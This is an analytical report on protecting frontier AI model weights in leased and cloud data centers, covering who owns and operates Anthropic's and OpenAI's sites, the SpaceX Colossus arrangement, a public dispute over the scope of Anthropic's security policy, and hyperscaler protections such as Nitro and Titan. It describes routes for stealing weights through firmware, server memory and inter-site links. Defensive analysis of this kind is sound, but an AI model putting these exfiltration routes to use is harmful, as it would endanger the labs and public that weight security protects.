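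OpenAI had planned to expand its Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but sent that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then made a deal with Crusoe, Abilene's builder, for an adjacent 900-megawatt site. Anyone assessing Abilene's security would need to know whether the two sites share guards, technicians or network connections.

#### Milam County

SB Energy, SoftBank's subsidiary, is building and operating the Milam County site. Epoch AI inferred from announcements made in 2025 that SoftBank would own the hardware. As of April 2026, no computing was running there. Operating the site probably means running the building and its power supply, which is SB Energy's business, so it is unclear who will administer the servers. OpenAI could administer them itself, which would give it more control than it has at Abilene, even if SoftBank's group owned everything on the site.

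#### The Fluidstack sites

Ownership is most divided at the five sites Fluidstack is preparing for Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf borrow the money and own the buildings. Fluidstack rents the finished space for an initial ten years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the capacity and for "deployment and operating services". Another company, AI XPV Platform, owns the chips. It was set up to buy racks of Google's chips with borrowed money and lease them to Anthropic.

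Neither TeraWulf's project companies nor AI XPV Platform needs access to the weights as long as everyone pays on time. The sites are self-controlled in the sense that matters for security if Anthropic administers the racks and decides who may enter. If Fluidstack does, Anthropic still relies on another company's administrators, as it would with a hyperscaler. In June 2026 the aggregator Particle News relayed a report that Anthropic planned to operate its own servers at leased sites to avoid cloud providers' markup. In October Anthropic's prospectus described chips in dedicated facilities operated on its behalf, according to Global Data Center Hub. That could mean that others run only the building or that they run the servers as well.

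#### Theseus and Project Rainier

Theseus, owned by Macquarie's funds and GIC, will own and operate its buildings. Macquarie calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", meaning the main tenant of a site that may have others. Dina describes the sites as dedicated to Anthropic alone, which better fits the title of Macquarie's press release. The leases should specify whether Anthropic is the only tenant, because a second tenant would bring its own staff and visitors. The announcement does not identify who will own the chips or operate the systems.

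Project Rainier is Amazon's name for clusters of its own Trainium chips, which Park lists among Anthropic's main sources of computing. Under an ordinary cloud contract, Amazon would own and administer the machines, but it might lease the building, as cloud companies sometimes do, or hire contractors to guard the site and make repairs. A hyperscaler's name on a cluster therefore doesn't establish who owns the building or who does all the work there.

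### Anthropic's models on SpaceX's machines

Colossus 1 is the hardest case because the tenant and the owner compete. Anthropic rents all of the site's computing capacity, so no other customer should be running software on the same machines. But SpaceX, which owns the chips according to Forlini, also trains Grok, a direct rival to Claude.

Anthropic's contracts are with the part of SpaceX that trains Grok. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic's prospectus as naming the other party SpaceX.AI LLC, and xAI is now called SpaceXAI. The available accounts mention no separate property company between Anthropic and the people who work on Grok.

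Musk called the deal a lease, but SpaceX's prospectus, in the passage Willison reproduces, calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" that provide access to computing capacity. If Anthropic were leasing a building, it would bring in its own administrators, whereas a cloud service normally leaves the owner in charge of the firmware and the network. The table above lists SpaceX as the probable system operator because the prospectus is a legal document and Musk's remark was a social media post. The contracts could still give Anthropic more control than their title suggests.

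#### What SpaceX could do

If Anthropic served a Claude model from Colossus 1, it could send the weights to Memphis encrypted and run the key service elsewhere, so that SpaceX couldn't read the file in transit or on disk. But once the servers had decrypted the weights, whoever controlled the firmware and underlying software could copy the portion held on each accelerator and reassemble the model, unless confidential computing blocked their access.

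Anthropic has to trust SpaceX before, during and after the contract. SpaceX used these machines for its own training first, so any altered firmware could already have been in place when Anthropic arrived. During the contract, Anthropic has to trust SpaceX not to use the management controllers to get into the servers or record the traffic between them, and to stop its technicians from attaching devices or removing disks. Afterwards, Anthropic has to trust SpaceX not to search the returned machines for leftover weights or passwords.

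SpaceX could also steal the weights more easily than most attackers. The size of the weights slows down an outsider, but SpaceX owns another data center nearby and presumably controls the network at both sites, so it could copy the weights from one to the other without crossing a boundary that Anthropic monitors. Constantin mentions delays on SpaceX's links between sites. Such delays can ruin a training run, because thousands of chips have to wait for one another, but they hardly slow the copying of a file. If those links still exist, Anthropic needs to know what separates its machines from them.

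Even without the weights, SpaceX could infer from the machines' power use and traffic volume when demand for Claude rises and roughly how much computing serving the model takes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could gain this kind of insight, and SpaceX is at least as well placed to do so.

#### Colossus 2

Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes a May post in which Musk explained why he was comfortable with the deal: "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2." Keeping Claude in a separate building from Grok's training would have offered some protection, whether or not Musk intended it, but that separation ended in June, when Anthropic started using Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI lists the campus's users as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, an AI coding toolmaker that SpaceX agreed to buy.

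Anthropic may now do most of its work with SpaceX at Colossus 2. As of the June prospectus, the agreements covered about 325,000 chips across both sites, roughly 100,000 more than at Colossus 1 alone. The monthly payment at full capacity has since risen to about two and a half times the June figure. Unless the price per chip rose steeply, most of the added capacity must be outside Colossus 1. Colossus 2 is the most likely place, since it had 946 megawatts of computing power in August, about three times as much as Colossus 1.

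SpaceX has an ordinary reason to send its own engineers onto that campus every day, because they maintain the machines that train Grok. Some of them may also maintain the machines that hold Claude. SpaceX rents computing to Google as well, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). If Google's machines are also at Colossus 2, a third frontier developer has a claim to access there.

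The exposure also depends on which models Anthropic runs on these machines. Anthropic presented the first deal as a way to raise usage limits for customers, which suggests the machines serve finished models. But the prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes Anthropic's computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides it. Anthropic could limit the damage by keeping its newest unreleased models off SpaceX's sites, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

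#### What holds SpaceX back

The best reason to expect SpaceX not to steal model weights is financial. It now earns more than half its revenue by renting computing to Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen reports. If Anthropic caught it stealing, SpaceX would probably lose both customers and deter others, and Anthropic would sue. A stolen model would also be hard to use openly, since its answers might reveal where it came from.

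But this deters the company much more than it deters a single engineer, who might sell the weights or take them to another employer. It also works only if Anthropic has a good chance of noticing the theft. SpaceX could secretly use a copy to study how Claude works or to generate training material for Grok, and Anthropic might never find out.

The two companies have said very little in public about technical safeguards. The Decoder's article on the deal quotes Anthropic's condition that its supply chain of hardware, networking and facilities "will be secure", which is a statement of intent and doesn't specify who administers the servers or holds the keys. Anthropic's deputy security chief said in 2025 that all the company's deployment environments get the same protections, but SpaceX was not yet one of them. SpaceX's summary for investors covers only commercial terms.

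Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX may well contain strict rules. Anthropic has enough bargaining power that it could have demanded its own administrators and locks and the right to inspect the firmware, and it would have good reason not to publish the details. If it got none of these, it is relying mainly on SpaceX's wish to keep it as a customer.

### When a lease ends or a lender takes over

When each of these arrangements ends, the machines pass to someone else. SpaceX expects to find another use for Anthropic's capacity easily. AI XPV Platform's racks are returned after five years. Equipment should leave regularly even at sites with much longer leases, since OpenAI's Chris Lehane expects data center hardware to need updating every three to five years.

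An orderly handover is manageable. Accelerator memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and a lab can make encrypted disks unreadable by destroying the keys, which it can do remotely if it controls them itself. Passwords and network credentials need more care, since one left behind could let the next user into the lab's other systems.

A default is more complicated, because the lab might lose access to machines that are still running. At the Fluidstack sites, the lenders hold the buildings and racks as collateral, and two guarantors have their own rights. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has ample cash, so this looks unlikely for now.

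The other guarantee, Google's backing of Fluidstack's rent, could affect Anthropic even if Anthropic pays its bills on time. At Lake Mariner, Google can take over the building lease if Fluidstack defaults. Anthropic's landlord would then be a competitor that also designs the chips in the building. Anthropic may accept this, since Google already hosts Claude in its own cloud, but it would still want its contract to specify whether Google could replace the guards and technicians, and with how much notice.

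### Questions to ask of any site

To judge how well a site protects a lab's weights, an assessor could start by asking who owns, leases and operates it, and should ask to see the contracts and access lists that support the answers.

1. Which company holds each of the five roles, and which contractors do the actual work? A named operator may hire its guards from one agency and its technicians from another.
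2. Who can enter the machine rooms without the lab's consent? The lab should receive its own copy of the entry records.
3. Who can change the firmware on the servers and their management controllers, and did the lab check it before first use?
4. Who controls the encryption keys, and does the key service demand attestation before it releases one?
5. Can the system operator read the memory of a running server? If the lab relies on confidential computing to prevent this, it should confirm that every machine holding weights has it switched on.
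6. Could the system operator delete or alter the only logs of its own actions?
7. Which other customers share the network, the storage or the staff, and does the owner train competing models on the same campus?
8. Who takes away broken disks and servers, and who confirms their destruction?
9. When the lease ends, who keeps badges, passwords and remote access, and for how long? The lab needs enough time to erase its data before the owner reclaims the machines.
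10. If any company in the chain stops paying, who may take over the building, the chips or the lease? The lab should have a written right to shut down its machines and destroy its keys before a lender, a guarantor or a buyer gets in.

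## The case for lab-controlled sites: fewer people to trust

A lab that ran its own site could answer most of these questions without asking another company. It would hire the guards, install the firmware and keep the entry records itself, and no landlord or cloud provider would have staff near the machines. The case for lab-controlled sites starts with the idea that anyone who can reach the weights might steal them, so a lab should trust as few people as it can.

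Habryka made the point about trust in a forum post, Anthropic described its suppliers' conflict of interest in its prospectus, and the draft SL5 standard outlines a building designed to protect model weights. None of this is a plan for labs to take over their data centers. Habryka only asked Anthropic to change the wording of its policy, and a landlord could build what the SL5 draft describes.

### The least secure host

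The first premise of *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* is that a lab's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Every copy is the same, so a thief needs only one and will go for the easiest one to steal. Even if Anthropic guarded its own offices perfectly, a thief could still steal Claude's weights from a careless hosting company.

Habryka published the post in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. He understood Microsoft's data centers to be substantially less secure than the other two companies', and he guessed that many attackers without a state's resources could now access the weights. He had little confidence in this guess and offered no evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation. But the premise holds whichever host is least secure, and Anthropic has signed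 with several more since.

Running its own site helps a lab only if the lab can guard that site better than its weakest host guards theirs. The better that host's security is, the harder this becomes.

### Could a cloud executive take the weights?

Habryka was considering the possibility that a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft might try to steal a copy of Claude. His argument concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version then in force, included a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers who wanted the weights. The listed attackers included corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned that this covered any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic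 had therefore promised to protect the weights from its own hosts.

Habryka thought it could not keep that promise. An executive at the host could order staff to open an inference server. The host also runs the cameras and entry records, so its staff could alter the records. They could also quietly direct a new copy of the model to a machine of their choosing. Habryka considered it quite unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras at these sites, or entry records that the host could not change. He thought a competent team with unlimited access to a running server could read out the decrypted weights without much difficulty. He pointed to a paper in which Anthropic had described what data centers would need to prevent this, and wrote that most of those measures were not yet standard practice.

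The policy made an exception for about ten non-state groups that had the resources of a state and could invent new attacks using undisclosed software flaws. Habryka didn't think the exception covered the hyperscalers. He argued that a company that owns the data center doesn't need a new kind of attack, and that if Amazon and Google were on the list, far more than ten companies would belong on it.

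Habryka's evidence about the data centers was indirect. Anthropic may have negotiated protections that ordinary customers don't get, a possibility he acknowledged but doubted. Amazon also claims it designed its servers so that none of its operators can reach customers' data.

#### The hosts' conflict of interest

The executive would also need a reason to take the risk. A carmaker would have little use for Claude's weights, but a company that develops competing models, such as SpaceX, could learn a lot from them. The three hyperscalers also compete with Anthropic. The companies with the easiest physical access to Claude are therefore among those with the most to gain from copying it.

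Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three had an espionage team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He thought the resulting scandal would be a very big deal but not unprecedented, and compared it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

He also described how a theft might look profitable. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude raised its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and that Microsoft had a 10% chance of being caught. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10), and the expected loss is 10% of the cost of exposure. On these numbers, theft is profitable unless exposure would destroy more than 30% of the company's value.

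Max Hodak argued on Twitter that no executive would reason this way, because the theft would almost certainly be a felony, executives would go to prison, and Microsoft would suffer permanent damage. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had committed straightforward fraud with much less to gain. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve a theft, at least until AI is far more capable than it was then.

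The hosts also have a lot to lose from a scandal, which would endanger their investments in Anthropic and its $252 billion of cloud payments, and frighten their other customers. A secret theft ordered by executives is probably the least likely way for the conflict of interest to do harm. An engineer could move from the cloud division to the team that trains the company's own models, and bring along what he learned about Claude, without any executive's approval. Karnofsky's condition also matters for buildings that will still be in use in the 2030s. If the best model keeps becoming more valuable, a theft that made no sense in 2025 may make sense by then.

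### Who counts as an insider?

Anthropic's reply to Habryka was mostly about the scope of its promise. Clinton, the deputy security chief, had commented that the same protections applied everywhere. Habryka then asked him whether he was confident that none of the three hosts could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 policy update had dealt with the concern. Karnofsky made the same point publicly and called the scenario out of scope.

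ASL-3 had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The update changed a footnote to also exclude "sophisticated insiders", people who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. In the policy history on its website, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. The change mattered a lot in this dispute. If the hosts' executives are sophisticated insiders, Anthropic had never promised to stop them, but if they are outsiders, they belong with the corporate espionage teams it had promised to stop.

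Karnofsky thought his reading was the natural one. He cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support it, and argued that people with authorized access create much the same problem whoever employs them. Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many of whom knew something about security, and became confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He offered to bet on what a neutral judge would decide and gave himself a 75% chance of winning. Another participant in the discussion searched RAND's report on securing weights and found that almost every passage on insider threats mentions only employees. One passage gives employees as an example of insiders, so the term could include others.

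Anthropic's explanation of the update favors Habryka. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons for leaving these insiders out. The first is that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of stealing a model. Anthropic seems to have had its own workforce in mind, and this reason is hard to extend to the staff of three hyperscalers. The second reason would apply to cloud staff too. In the weapons scenarios that worried Anthropic, large numbers of people would need access to a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft.

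Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka answered that hardly anyone at the partners would have it, but that this didn't matter because a thief acts without authorization. He wanted to know how many people could get access to the machines.

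Karnofsky then said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and even after asking around he could not explain why the policy used broader words. He conceded that his narrower meaning puts an Amazon technician who can touch a server, but has no authorized access to the weights, back among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but he added that this wasn't his call and that he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. He also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone outside the policy's scope as a security incident.

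Habryka thought Karnofsky's impression was probably wrong. He ended by estimating that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and the motive to take Claude's weights, or perhaps only tens, depending on whom Anthropic had authorized at its partners.

By then, Clinton and Habryka disagreed more about a fact than about the meaning of a word. The question was whether someone with physical access to a server, but no authorized access to the weights, could extract them. Neither could settle this in public, because Clinton could not discuss partners and Habryka was reasoning from what data centers normally do. Counting the people with access can't answer the question, which depends on how the servers work.

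Habryka objected to Anthropic's promise because it did not match what the company was doing. He did not consider its use of the cloud especially reckless, and he wasn't even sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. He preferred that Anthropic openly exempt the big cloud providers. Failing that, it could replace the word "insider", or at least define it.

### What the rewritten policy states

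Karnofsky told Habryka that he would push for clearer wording in the next version, and that their exchange had made him doubt whether the policy should contain so much specific detail. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 with less detail. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, gives two of the company's reasons. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to add protections while others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead. It also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures.

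Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, no longer lists which attackers Anthropic must stop and which it may ignore. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The new version does not say whether the old exclusion of sophisticated insiders still applies. It mentions "malicious employees and other insiders" but does not define an insider or mention the staff of cloud companies.

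One passage that could still affect them recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4 for companies developing AI systems that could automate AI research. But these companies would need to defend their weights only against attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, not against other companies in it. If Google and Anthropic both joined, Anthropic would not have to defend its weights against Google, even though Google hosts Claude and competes with Anthropic.

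That makes sense for a policy about catastrophes, because a developer that follows the same safety rules is less likely than a terrorist group to cause a disaster with a stolen model. But it doesn't serve Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping Claude away from a competitor. The passage is also only a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

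Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, does review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. The agreements with SpaceX and the hyperscalers are major contracts. But the policy has no rule about the hosts' staff, so it is hard to say what the officer would check those agreements against.

Outsiders may not learn the result either. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including its security measures, but it can redact details that might help an attacker or that a contract with another company requires it to keep secret. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and outside reviewers must see it in some circumstances. In 2025 Habryka quoted a promise and accused Anthropic of breaking it, but the 2026 policy contains no promise about cloud staff specific enough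 to support a similar accusation.

### How much a smaller circle helps

The chance of at least one thief rises with the number of people in the trusted circle. To use an invented figure as an illustration, if each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a thief in a given year, independently of everyone else, the chance that all of them stay honest is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each person's chance and *n* is the number of people. With 2,500 people, that is about 78%, which leaves about a 22% chance of at least one thief.

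| Trusted circle | People | Chance of at least one thief |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of Habryka's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 | 2,500 | 22% |
| Middle of the 50 to 100 he had expected | 75 | 0.7% |
| 75 lab staff plus 500 guards, contractors and technicians | 575 | 5.6% |

The last row represents a lab-controlled site most fairly, because a lab that leaves the cloud still needs people to guard the doors and replace broken parts. The figure of 500 workers is also invented, but it isn't excessive compared with the 800 permanent jobs that Fluidstack expected at Anthropic's sites. With these workers included, the lab's own site cuts the risk to about a quarter. Leaving them out would make the risk appear to fall to a thirtieth, which greatly overstates the benefit.

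The calculation treats everyone in the circle as equally dangerous. An administrator who controls the firmware can do far more than a guard at the gate, so adding 500 guards and technicians probably overstates the risk at the lab's site. Many of the 2,500 people in the first row may also add less risk than the calculation assumes.

The estimate also counts everyone who tries to steal the weights, whether or not they succeed. If a hyperscaler's controls stopped nine in ten attempts, the risk from its 2,500 people would drop from 22% to 2.5%, less than half the 5.6% at a lab site without such controls. The lab loses the whole benefit of having fewer people to trust if an attempt there is more than about 4.3 times as likely to succeed as one at the hyperscaler. Headcounts don't show whether labs are that much worse at stopping thieves.

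The assumption of independence is also wrong. In Habryka's scenario, one executive orders others to help, so the risk depends little on the number of technicians in the building. A spy agency might also recruit several people at once. Moving the weights to the lab's own site would protect them from a cloud company's executives, whatever the size of the workforce, but the lab's own executives would have fewer outsiders to get past.

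Independence also matters if the lab sets up its controls so that theft requires two people. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included this sort of control. Employees would lose standing high-level access to the weights and would need other people's approval for temporary access. If a theft needs two thieves, and each person still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming one, the chance of there being at least two is 2.6% among 2,500 people and 0.16% among 575. The smaller group is therefore about 17 times less likely to contain enough thieves, compared with about four times when one thief is enough, and the two thieves would still have to find each other. The rule only works if nobody can get around it, and a system operator who can read a server's memory may not need anyone's approval. A lab that administers its own servers can apply the rule to its system operators as well.

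The calculation leaves out hackers who steal an honest employee's password. More people with access means more accounts to attack, which is another reason to give fewer people access, though a company with many employees may protect their accounts better.

### A building with one purpose

A lab that controls a site can also change the building to make stealing the weights harder for everyone inside. A shared cloud has to give many kinds of customers fast connections and freedom to run what they like, but a site that only trains or serves one lab's models can do without much of this.

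A lab could, for example, cap a site's outgoing network connection. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to leave the building. Some of RAND's experts feared that caps would cripple ordinary work, but they would disrupt a training site less because it takes in large amounts of data and has to send out very little until the model is finished. A site that serves users sends out mostly text, which is tiny compared with the weights. Caps are much harder to use when a training run spans several data centers, because the sites must constantly exchange updates.

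Controlling the building also makes it easier to inspect. The plans Anthropic described in 2024 included regular sweeps for hidden surveillance devices and intruders, and practice break-ins by testers. Anthropic also intended to plant fake model weights to expose anyone who opened them, which it can do in a rented cluster too. But it would need a hyperscaler's permission to sweep the machine rooms or stage a break-in. The hyperscaler has good reason to refuse, because the same rooms may hold other customers' machines.

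None of this strictly requires the lab to run the site. Hyperscalers already operate high-security clouds for governments, and Habryka contrasted their precautions with those at the ordinary data centers where he believed Claude was running. A lab could pay for the same treatment. The design argument therefore supports dedicated sites better than it supports lab-run ones. A lab that runs its own site can make these changes without negotiating each one, and can keep them when a landlord would find them inconvenient.

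### A new site can add to the risk

Opening a safer site increases the total risk of theft if the lab also keeps its weights at the old ones. Suppose four companies host a lab's weights and each has a 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If the lab then puts the same weights in its own site, which has a risk of 0.5%, the total rises to 4.4%. These numbers are also invented, but storing the weights at another site always adds some risk, however safe that site is.

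The example also shows that Habryka's first premise understates the risk for a lab with many hosts. No host in the example has a risk above 1%, but the lab's total risk is nearly 4% because a thief has four chances.

The new site helps only if the lab removes the weights from the old ones. If the lab closed one of the four when it opened its own, the total would fall to 3.5%. If it left all four, the total would be 0.5%. Anthropic can't leave all four any time soon without wasting the cloud payments it has already promised. Its customers also buy Claude through those companies' clouds, so the finished models have to be there.

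But a lab could train and test a new model on its own site and send copies to other companies only when it released the model to customers. Until then the model's risk would be 0.5% a year instead of 4.4%. A model that spent its first six months on the lab's site alone and the next six with all five hosts would have a risk of about 2.5% over the year, a little over half the 4.4% it would have with all five from the start.

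The months before release are also when a theft would do the most damage. A competitor who stole an unreleased model would get something no customer can buy yet, and would learn what the lab was about to do. The lab may also not have finished testing the model's capabilities. After release, competitors can study the model's answers without stealing it, and newer models soon make it less valuable.

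Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, to make it harder for hackers to steal their weights. The company plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It also delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, partly to improve the protection of its weights. The delay is the clearest public sign so far that Anthropic will accept a later start to protect its weights. The report is weaker evidence for lab-run sites, because a restricted cluster can be in a hyperscaler's building as easily as in a lab's own.

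To keep unreleased models on its own site, a lab also needs a site big enough for its largest training runs and for the researchers who use the model every day before customers do. OpenAI's campus in Georgia might eventually be large enough, but it will have no power before 2028. To hold back a new model, Anthropic would have to take some of its best machines out of the pool it shares across all its work and leave them idle whenever the restricted work didn't need them.

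## The case for hyperscalers: security skills that are hard to copy

A lab that runs its own site has to trust fewer people, but it loses that benefit if an attempted theft is several times as likely to succeed there as at a hyperscaler. The case for staying with a hyperscaler is that the difference could easily be that large. A commenter on Habryka's post argued that a well-built cloud doesn't let individual operators bypass its access controls, even if they can walk into the data hall.

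On this view, a lab that leaves a hyperscaler gives up protections that Amazon and Google spent many years building. Most of what is publicly known about these protections comes from the two companies' own documents, which describe the designs in detail but include few measurements. The documents are therefore poor evidence of how well the protections work, but they are detailed enough to judge how hard each one would be to copy.

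### Checking a server before it starts

A server's firmware runs before the operating system, so tampered firmware can hide from security software that loads later. Hyperscalers deal with this by adding a separate chip that starts first. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its version the Nitro System. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a controller chip that starts from code fixed at manufacture and checks each later stage of its own software before running it. If anything has changed, the keys needed to continue stay locked and the machine goes out of service. A second chip holds the server's main processors in reset, so they can't run until the controller has checked the firmware on the main board.

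The second chip also sits between the main processor and the baseboard management controller used for remote repairs, so AWS can block the path between them.

Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes a similar chip for servers and network equipment. Google can also use Titan to revoke old firmware, which stops an attacker from reinstalling a genuine earlier version with a known flaw. A newer design, Caliptra, puts the check inside the processor, because someone who can reach the circuit board could tamper with the wiring between separate chips.

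Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and launched Nitro two years later. Google designs its own server boards and leaves off connectors that an intruder could use for debugging. A lab with a handful of sites is unlikely to design its own chips and boards for security alone. But Caliptra and OpenTitan, the project Google uses for its Titan chips, are both open source, so other manufacturers can build on them. A lab can therefore buy much of this protection with its servers. It would still have to keep a list of approved firmware for every part in the building, and remove machines that fail the check even when a training run needs them.

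### Running machines without logging in

An administrator who can run any command on a server can copy the weights, and so can a hacker who steals the administrator's password. Google has removed this kind of access for most of its staff. They instead use "safe proxies", programs that accept only certain commands and require a second employee to approve risky ones, such as reading or deleting data. An engineer who needs broader access must give a business reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access usually lasts less than a day.

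However, a few teams that work on the lowest layers of the system can still log in with approval. If the normal tools lock everyone out, one person may log in alone using keys that Google stores offline, and Google records the whole session. Google also admits that some services take longer than others to adopt its latest controls.

A lab couldn't buy most of this, because it consists of in-house tools and working habits. Google used ordinary remote logins for years. It first monitored them centrally, then replaced them with narrower tools. A lab opening a new site has no old tools to replace, so it could forbid these logins from the first day. But it would need a safe tool for every repair its engineers might have to make, and large new clusters fail in ways nobody planned for. It would also need someone on duty at all hours who understands requests well enough to know which to refuse.

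These controls restrain the host's staff but not the lab's own researchers, so a lab has to build similar controls for its own people even if it stays in the cloud. Research makes this harder, because Google concedes that its rule against running unreviewed code can slow down experiments and the early development of new systems, and a frontier lab does a great deal of both.

### Doors, racks and drives

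*One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) describes six layers of physical security at Google. At some of them, staff swipe a badge and step into a tube-shaped doorway that holds one person and scans their eyes. Deliveries arrive in a room separated from the rest of the building, with a guard present. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that authorized staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice before reaching the machines.

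A lab can buy this equipment and hire the guards, even in a building it doesn't own. When Google rents space in other companies' data centers, it runs its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors, independently of the landlord's. A lab that negotiated the same terms would have entry records that its landlord couldn't alter. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had such records at its hosts.

A technician who is authorized to be in the room is harder to guard against. Google plans for this by removing or disabling exposed ports, monitoring storage drives for tampering and, in some cases, locking the racks. Sensors report when someone opens a rack door or a server's case. If both happen together, the system can treat it as an attack, wipe sensitive data from the affected machines, cut the rack off from the network and move its work elsewhere.

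Moving the work requires spare machines. A hyperscaler usually has some nearby, but a lab that has put every accelerator into one training run may not. A false alarm that wiped one rack could stop the whole run until engineers restored it from a checkpoint. After a few of these interruptions, the engineers would be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive.

Disposing of drives securely is easier to copy, because a lab can buy tags and a shredder and train people to use them every time. Google tags each drive and scans the tag from installation to removal. Before a used drive leaves Google's custody, staff erase it and two independent checks confirm the result. If a drive fails, staff shred it on site.

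Google encrypts traffic between machines in its cloud but exempts some high-performance work when the traffic stays inside a data center's physical defenses. This gap matters more for AI labs than for most customers because training, which is very sensitive to network delays, is an obvious candidate for the exemption. If Google applies it to training, only the building's physical security would stop someone from tapping a cable and recording unencrypted traffic.

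### Attack tests and threat intelligence

Hyperscalers employ red teams, groups of staff who attack their own company to find weaknesses and test whether the attacks are noticed. Google also pays outsiders who report flaws, and its Project Zero team looks for undisclosed flaws in widely used software. A lab can also hire a red team and pay outside testers.

Threat intelligence, or knowledge of who is attacking and how, depends more on size. An attacker who breaks into one customer's systems leaves traces, such as a network address, a malicious file or an unusual series of commands. A provider with many customers can search for the same traces in its other customers' systems and warn the next target. A lab that runs its own site sees only attacks on itself.

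A lab that runs its own data centers can buy some of the information about attacks that a hyperscaler has. Google sells threat intelligence to its cloud customers and owns VirusTotal, a database of malicious software, but it doesn't sell everything its staff can see on its own network. Information about attacks on others helps least against the attackers a frontier lab has most reason to fear. A spy agency that wants one lab's weights may prepare tools for that lab alone, so there would be no earlier victim to learn from.

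### Approval for secret work

AWS submits to continuous audits and holds certifications from accreditation bodies in many countries and industries. For classified work, American officials also inspect the building and the network, vet the staff, and require a system separate from the commercial cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all approved to run such systems.

A company can get this clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor needs the company for classified work and sponsors it. Hyperscalers therefore have practice with the kind of building that the draft SL5 standard uses as its model, while a lab would have to hire people who gained that practice elsewhere. But the approval covers only the separate sites, not a hyperscaler's ordinary data centers.

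### The Nitro claim and NCC Group's review

Amazon makes the strongest claim of the three hyperscalers. AWS states that nobody, not even an operator with the highest privileges, can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory a customer is using. Operators maintain the servers through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives them a customer's data. AWS makes the same claim about servers with its Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses at Project Rainier. Amazon lists model weights among the data that an AI infrastructure operator must be unable to access.

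In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the claim. The French version of its report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), concluded that the design fully supported all seven of AWS's specific claims. The English version, as AWS quotes it, found "no gaps in the Nitro System" that would undermine them. The reviewers also noted that the design deliberately limits a malicious operator to damage resembling a small hardware failure. The operator might take some machines down but couldn't read their contents.

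Redford and Kuan reviewed the design. They interviewed AWS's engineers and read its documents, but did no hands-on testing and couldn't confirm that AWS had built what it described. The review did not cover the Nitro cards, their firmware and software, the hypervisor (the program that divides a server among customers) or the physical security of the data centers.

The last omission matters for the argument in the comments on Habryka's post. The commenter cited the review as independent proof that physical access to a server doesn't give access to the data on it. Habryka stood by his view that a team with unlimited access to the machine could read the weights. The review can't settle this, because it didn't cover attackers with physical access. Both could be right about different routes, since Nitro may completely prevent access through logins but still be vulnerable to someone who opens the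 server with the right equipment.

Redford and Kuan also offer no assurance about changes AWS might later choose or be forced to make. AWS writes and signs the firmware, so the company could change what the firmware allows. Nitro therefore protects much better against one dishonest administrator than against an order from executives at a host that also competes with the lab.

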